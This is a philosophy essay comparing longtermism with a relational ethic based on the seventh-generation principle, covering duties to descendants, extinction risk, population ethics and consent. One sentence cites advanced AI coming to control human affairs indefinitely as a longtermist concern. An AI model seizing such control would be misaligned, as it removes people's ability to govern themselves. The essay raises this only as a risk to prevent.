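A chain of councils that each look seven generations ahead could still leave a gap. Suppose a council buries waste in containers that will leak after two hundred years, just beyond the seventh generation if a generation is twenty-five years. By the time a later council has to consider the people who will be harmed, the waste is already in the ground. The gap closes if each council also owes its successors the ability to keep the mandate themselves, which seems a natural reading of a duty that passes from one officeholder to the next. Each council then helps protect the distant future by leaving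 the next one able to do the same, and none has to estimate how many people will ever live.

In *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?*, Bastian (2024) also argues that we should judge ways of thinking about time by the relationships they support, rather than by the length of their horizon. The argument draws on Whyte's kinship time. Bastian's main example is the Clock of the Long Now, which the Long Now Foundation is building inside a mountain in Texas to run for ten thousand years. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the site and is paying for the clock, at an initial cost of $42 million, which an Amazon delivery driver would have to work at least 1,346 years to earn. Bastian calls such projects "chronowashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because they let people display concern for the future while distracting attention from exploitation now.

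Bastian criticizes the clock and a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson, not MacAskill or effective altruism. Muñoz-Sueiro's *Longtermism*, a glossary entry for the environmental humanities, applies the criticism to longtermism. It only partly fits, because MacAskill's argument rests on how many people could live in the future and whether we can help them, and a longer horizon is only a means to that. The same criticism applies to careless uses of the seventh-generation principle, as when a government promises to think seven generations ahead while ignoring a poisoned river.

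Relational duties also give people a strong reason to prevent extinction. Extinction would leave no descendants, nobody to hold the chiefs' titles and nobody to carry out what earlier generations hoped for. Crary treats longtermists' attention to extinction as a dangerous obsession, and may be right about how they rank it against other harms. But a council that took the seventh generation seriously could not treat human survival as a minor concern.

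The council's reason, however, would not grow with the size of the future. If scientists discovered that humanity could last two million years instead of one, the longtermist's 16 billion expected lives would become 32 billion and the case for spending money on survival would double, but the council's obligation to the next seven generations would stay the same.

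## Which versions of longtermism could a relational ethic accept?

Someone who grounds duties to the future in relationships can readily accept that future people matter. They can also treat the long-term future as a key priority, though not for MacAskill's main reason. They can accept strong longtermism only as advice about how to use the money and time left after they have met their other duties.

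### Distant descendants and living strangers

Chiefs who have a duty to the unborn agree that some future people matter. It is less obvious that people living in a million years matter, because kinship seems to weaken over generations. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has suggested that the present generation as a whole is less closely related to more distant generations and so ought to care less about them.

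Riedener doubts that this reduces the duty much. We are at least as closely related to a distant descendant as to an unrelated living stranger, and we ought to care a good deal about living strangers. Kinship therefore can't justify caring less about people in the far future than about earthquake victims on another continent.

A relational ethic doesn't need to discount for time itself. Riedener calculates that if each year's delay made a benefit 0.01 per cent less important, our interests would count more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as much as those of people in a million years. He asks us to imagine that the universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years and nobody notices. You would have just as much reason today to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow, even though the freeze would delay it by a thousand years. The relationship is the same after the freeze as before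 it, so on this point a relational ethic agrees with temporal neutrality.

### Ord's partnership of generations

Toby Ord offers a reason to protect the future that doesn't depend on how many people it will contain. Like Burke, he sees the generations as partners. Because time runs in one direction, it is much easier to help people who come after us than people who came before, so the duties in this partnership all flow forward. We have these duties because of what earlier generations did for us when we were the future people, and since we can't repay them, we pass the benefit on. Ord makes this idea a foundation of his argument, while MacAskill puts a similar one in a note.

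Most of this would suit a relational ethic. The main difficulty is the word "all", because a relational ethic also includes being accountable to ancestors and repairing past wrongs. Ord's partners are also humanity in general, while a chief's are one nation, though a person can belong to both partnerships.

Our obligations in such a partnership depend on what we received, so they don't grow with the number of people still to come. After presenting Ord's argument, the introduction for newcomers that calls the Iroquois a forerunner concedes that reasons of this kind may fall a little short of making the long-term future a key priority, because that conclusion plausibly requires some sensitivity to the future's potential scale. Wiblin (2017), in *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, is less careful, calling the welfare of future generations our number one moral concern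 whatever moral framework we start from.

The concession may even be too large. A duty can be urgent because the thing it protects is in danger and few people are protecting it. According to the same introduction, longtermist causes received an estimated total of roughly $200 million a year when it was written, less than 5 per cent of what Americans spend on ice cream. A generation that has the weapons to end the partnership, and spends that little on preventing it, has good reason to make prevention a priority. It could do so without estimating how many people will live in the next million years, and could give the return of stolen land the same priority.

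### The two forms of strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill separate a claim about what is best from a claim about what we ought to do. The first, axiological strong longtermism, holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The second, deontic strong longtermism, holds that people ought to choose such an option in those decisions. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

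"The Case for Strong Longtermism" is about how a society or a person should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person should choose. It counts everything after about a hundred years from now as the far future. A council that thinks about the seventh generation is therefore already thinking about the far future, since that generation is 175 years away even on the shorter count. But the council has not compared the total good at stake before and after the hundred-year mark.

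In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare the cost of saving lives by deflecting asteroids with the cost of saving them with malaria bednets. They cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would halve the risk of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. They assume ten billion people per century and a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years, which gives 100 trillion expected future people. Lowering the risk by one in two million would therefore save 50 million expected lives, at $400 each. Bednets save a life for about $4,000.

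A person could accept every figure here and still deny having a duty to pay for the asteroid system. Greaves and MacAskill need a further argument to show that the option with the best outcome is also obligatory.

### The argument from high stakes

Their argument has two premises. The first is that people ought to choose an option close to the best when three conditions hold: a great deal of value is at stake, the choice breaks no serious moral prohibition, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. The second is that today's most important decisions meet all three conditions. So in those decisions people ought to choose an option close to the best. If axiological strong longtermism is true, that option will also be close to the best for the far future.

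Greaves and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a shallow pond. If a child asks you to wade in to fetch a football, you may reasonably refuse to ruin your clothes, even if the child's joy would outweigh your annoyance. If the child is drowning, you must wade in. They think protecting the long-term future is more like saving the drowning child.

The first premise is weaker than it may sound. Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong whatever the stakes, and that parents may always be permitted to save their own child. Chappell, who defends the premise in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, calls it extremely modest and compatible with absolute prohibitions. So someone who believes nothing can outweigh certain duties to kin or land can accept the first premise but reject the second wherever one of those duties applies.

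Such a person would also find the list of conditions incomplete. Greaves and MacAskill describe saving your own child as permitted, but most parents think they owe it to the child. The premise needs a further condition, that the choice neglects no serious duty to particular people or places. With that condition, the second premise is true of some decisions and false of others. A well-paid professional choosing between two charities probably neglects nobody in particular, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this sort of choice as their clearest case. They admit that a society's decision about how much to spend on the far future is less clear. A government that holds a stolen valley shouldn't count it among its resources for doing good, just as a tenant shouldn't give the rent money to charity.

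The argument therefore persuades the relational thinker only in part. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney reach a compatible view from the longtermist side. They hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of strong longtermism, and leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues against the first premise. In his example, Lisa has to spend a million dollars from a will on medical treatment. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over hundreds of years. Many philosophers think that no number of minor ailments can outweigh a death. On their view, Lisa should save the one person, however much good the foundation would do in total.

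Greaves and MacAskill answer that ignoring small benefits to each person would excuse too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, makes only a tiny difference to any other individual's prospects, yet may be required to act. But the soldier and the voter also have a relational reason to act, because they owe their fellow citizens a share of a common effort, so the examples don't show that the sum of small benefits creates the duty. Greaves and MacAskill also concede in a note that none of the examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, as a choice between present and future people often does.

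### Extreme cases

Anyone who says a duty can never be outweighed has to defend that claim in extreme cases. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless engineers launch a rocket from the only suitable site, which is a nation's burial ground. If the duty to protect the ground has no exceptions, the nation must refuse, and its own descendants will never be born.

The best answer is that the duty gives way when keeping it would destroy the people it is meant to serve. The nation wouldn't have to give up a community's water for a 0.02-point cut in extinction risk, because the community would very probably survive either way. But the nation still has to say how likely the disaster must be before it allows the launch. That threshold surely lies somewhere between one in ten billion and one in ten.

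Small risks also make an absolute duty hard to follow. If nothing may outweigh the duty to keep a river clean, nobody may drive a fuel truck across a bridge over it, since the truck might crash. A workable version of the duty has to disregard very small risks or weigh them against other things.

Neither longtermism nor a relational ethic has a satisfactory rule for very unlikely disasters. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand people for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a thousand times as many expected lives, but it almost certainly lets the thousand die without saving anyone. They grant that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and they count this among the most plausible ways for their case for longtermism to fail. They tentatively stand by that case because a rule that avoids such gambles must at some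 point let a very slight drop in probability outweigh any increase in the number of people who could be saved, however large.

Conflicts as stark as the one over the burial ground should be rare. In a note on whether their view could justify atrocities, Greaves and MacAskill say that serious prohibitions may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to do similar long-term good. A nation could fairly ask the engineers to find that other way before asking for its land.

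### Would a longtermist life be alienating?

Riedener objects that people who lived by strong longtermism would live inauthentically. He describes Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who took up Zen through a former partner and has never really valued it. Her life is inauthentic because she organises it around something whose value she doesn't appreciate. Riedener thinks people who devoted themselves to the far future would be in a similar position. In a million years, for example, people might sense magnetic fields and enjoy performances in which magnets move around them. We can't appreciate what would be good about that. We can only want those people's lives to go well, without knowing what that would consist of.

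Riedener makes a parallel argument about meaning. In his example, Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Imani's life adds more meaning to Djamila's than to Egan's, because so much of what is good in it reflects Djamila's care and character. Our effect on people in a million years would be even more accidental than Egan's effect on Imani. Riedener concludes that we often have most reason to act for people closer to us in time, no matter how many far-future people are at stake. He also thinks that we should probably spend much more on the far future than we do, so he is arguing only against deontic strong longtermism.

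The argument needs two assumptions, which Riedener admits are controversial. One is that a good life consists at least partly of things such as friendship, achievement and virtue, not only of pleasure or satisfied desires. The other is that far-future lives will be radically different from ours in ways we can't foresee. A longtermist who thinks that only pleasure matters can reject the first assumption and reply that we understand pleasure well enough to want it for anyone.

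A later essay tries to strengthen this objection. Its authors point out that people in the far future will probably still want safety and company, however strange their lives are, so Riedener's second assumption is doubtful too. They object instead to temporal neutrality itself, which they think requires people to abandon their own standpoint. Without one, they argue, people can't tell which of countless good acts to perform or why any of them should matter to them. This version doesn't need Riedener's assumptions, but it is less specific to longtermism, since they admit that it applies to any ethic that takes a universal point of view. Longtermists can also reply that expected value gives them a way to rank their options, however rough.

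Neither version threatens the seventh-generation principle. Riedener counts everyone in the next couple of hundred years as a contemporary, which covers all seven generations if each lasts twenty-five years, and his far future starts at around ten thousand years. The later essay fits Haudenosaunee teaching less well because it treats it as natural that the welfare of those around us matters most, whereas Lyons says the Peacemaker told leaders not to think of their own generation.

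### Where the practical advice differs

Longtermists and relational thinkers can agree on the most familiar dangers. Greaves and colleagues want to prevent climate change because some of its damage, such as the loss of species and coral reefs, is close to permanent. A nuclear war would kill living people, poison land and perhaps leave no descendants, so both views give ample reason to prevent one.

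Longtermists and people who hold a relational ethic may still have different reasons for the same policy. MacAskill wants to leave coal in the ground partly because survivors of a collapse might need it to industrialise again. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of his book, Read and Torres object that doing so would repeat the pattern that led to the collapse. If engineers invented a good substitute for coal, MacAskill would lose this reason to leave it in the ground, but someone who regards the land as a relative would still have theirs.

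Small reductions in extinction risk are more divisive. The asteroid system costs $400 per expected life saved only if the calculation includes 100 trillion future people. Cutting the risk by one in two million saves an expected 4,000 of the eight billion people alive today, at $5 million each. Adding the 45 billion people of Lyons's seven long generations lowers the cost to about $750,000. Someone who counted only those people and wanted to save as many as possible would fund bednets first.

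Space settlement widens the gap between longtermism and a relational ethic. Greaves and MacAskill use an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> future lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, and 10<sup>36</sup> if it fills the Milky Way. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives, far more than the total for Earth. A relational ethic could allow people to leave, and would still count those born on other planets as descendants. But people have no duty to their existing relatives to fill a galaxy with new ones, and on Watene's account the settlers would be leaving relatives behind, including their rivers.

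### Are more people better?

The deeper disagreement is about whether extra people make the world better. MacAskill argues that they do if their lives are good, because "more of a good thing is better". He writes that a civilisation that is twice as large or lasts twice as long is twice as good, if its people are sufficiently well off.

Read and Torres imagine a world of 100 people, each with 100 units of happiness, or 10,000 in total. Doubling everyone's happiness would bring the total to 20,000. Adding 20,000 people with one unit each would bring it to 30,000, and Read and Torres say that MacAskill must prefer this, although most people would not. The example is a serious problem for anyone who only adds up happiness. MacAskill's proviso partly answers it, since he can deny that people with one unit each are sufficiently well off.

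Read and Torres's other example is harder for him to avoid. In World A, 20 billion people live at once, wreck everything and enjoy themselves until the end. In World B, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, or 10 billion in all. If the lives are equally good, World A contains twice as much happiness. Read and Torres prefer World B, and a relational ethic gives a clear reason to agree, because each generation in World B receives something and hands it on, while the people of World A leave nothing to anyone.

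That is a reason to value continuity rather than a larger population. A couple who raise two children well have not failed anyone by not having ten. Valuing continuity also doesn't support Read and Torres's call for lower birth rates everywhere, because a small nation trying to keep its language alive may badly want more children.

Someone can reject MacAskill's view of extra people and still accept strong longtermism. Greaves and colleagues point out that people can also affect how well later generations live, whoever they turn out to be. Their main example is advanced AI, which could come to control human affairs and last indefinitely. Someone who sees no value in a larger population would still have reason to prevent a bad AI system from governing their descendants.

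### Leaving the choice to later generations

Trying to improve later generations' lives can also mean making their choices for them. One longtermist, writing for others in the movement, compares this to how European colonists saw North America, as a vast and desirable resource that other people hoped to use differently but were too weak to defend. The colonists may have thought their plans were better for everyone, and warning the inhabitants would not have excused them.

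The writer wants longtermists to keep planning, since stopping would leave the future to people with fewer scruples. The writer proposes that they concentrate on preserving later generations' options, and that this aim override attempts to build any particular vision of a good world. The writer is not confident in this proposal, because some things, such as tuberculosis and factory farming, seem worth ruling out for good.

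A relational ethic could accept much of the longtermist case for keeping future generations' options open. It resembles the idea that each council should leave the next one able to keep the mandate, and the Haudenosaunee can amend their own law, which they call adding to the rafters. But chiefs hand down a particular land, law and language rather than options in general. A council that sold its valley and invested the money might give its descendants more choices and still fail to pass on what it held for them.

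The comparison with colonists also suggests an obligation that the proposal omits. The colonists wronged living people whose consent they could have sought. Longtermists who take the comparison seriously would need to keep the future open and also get the consent of living peoples whose land or way of life their plans affect.
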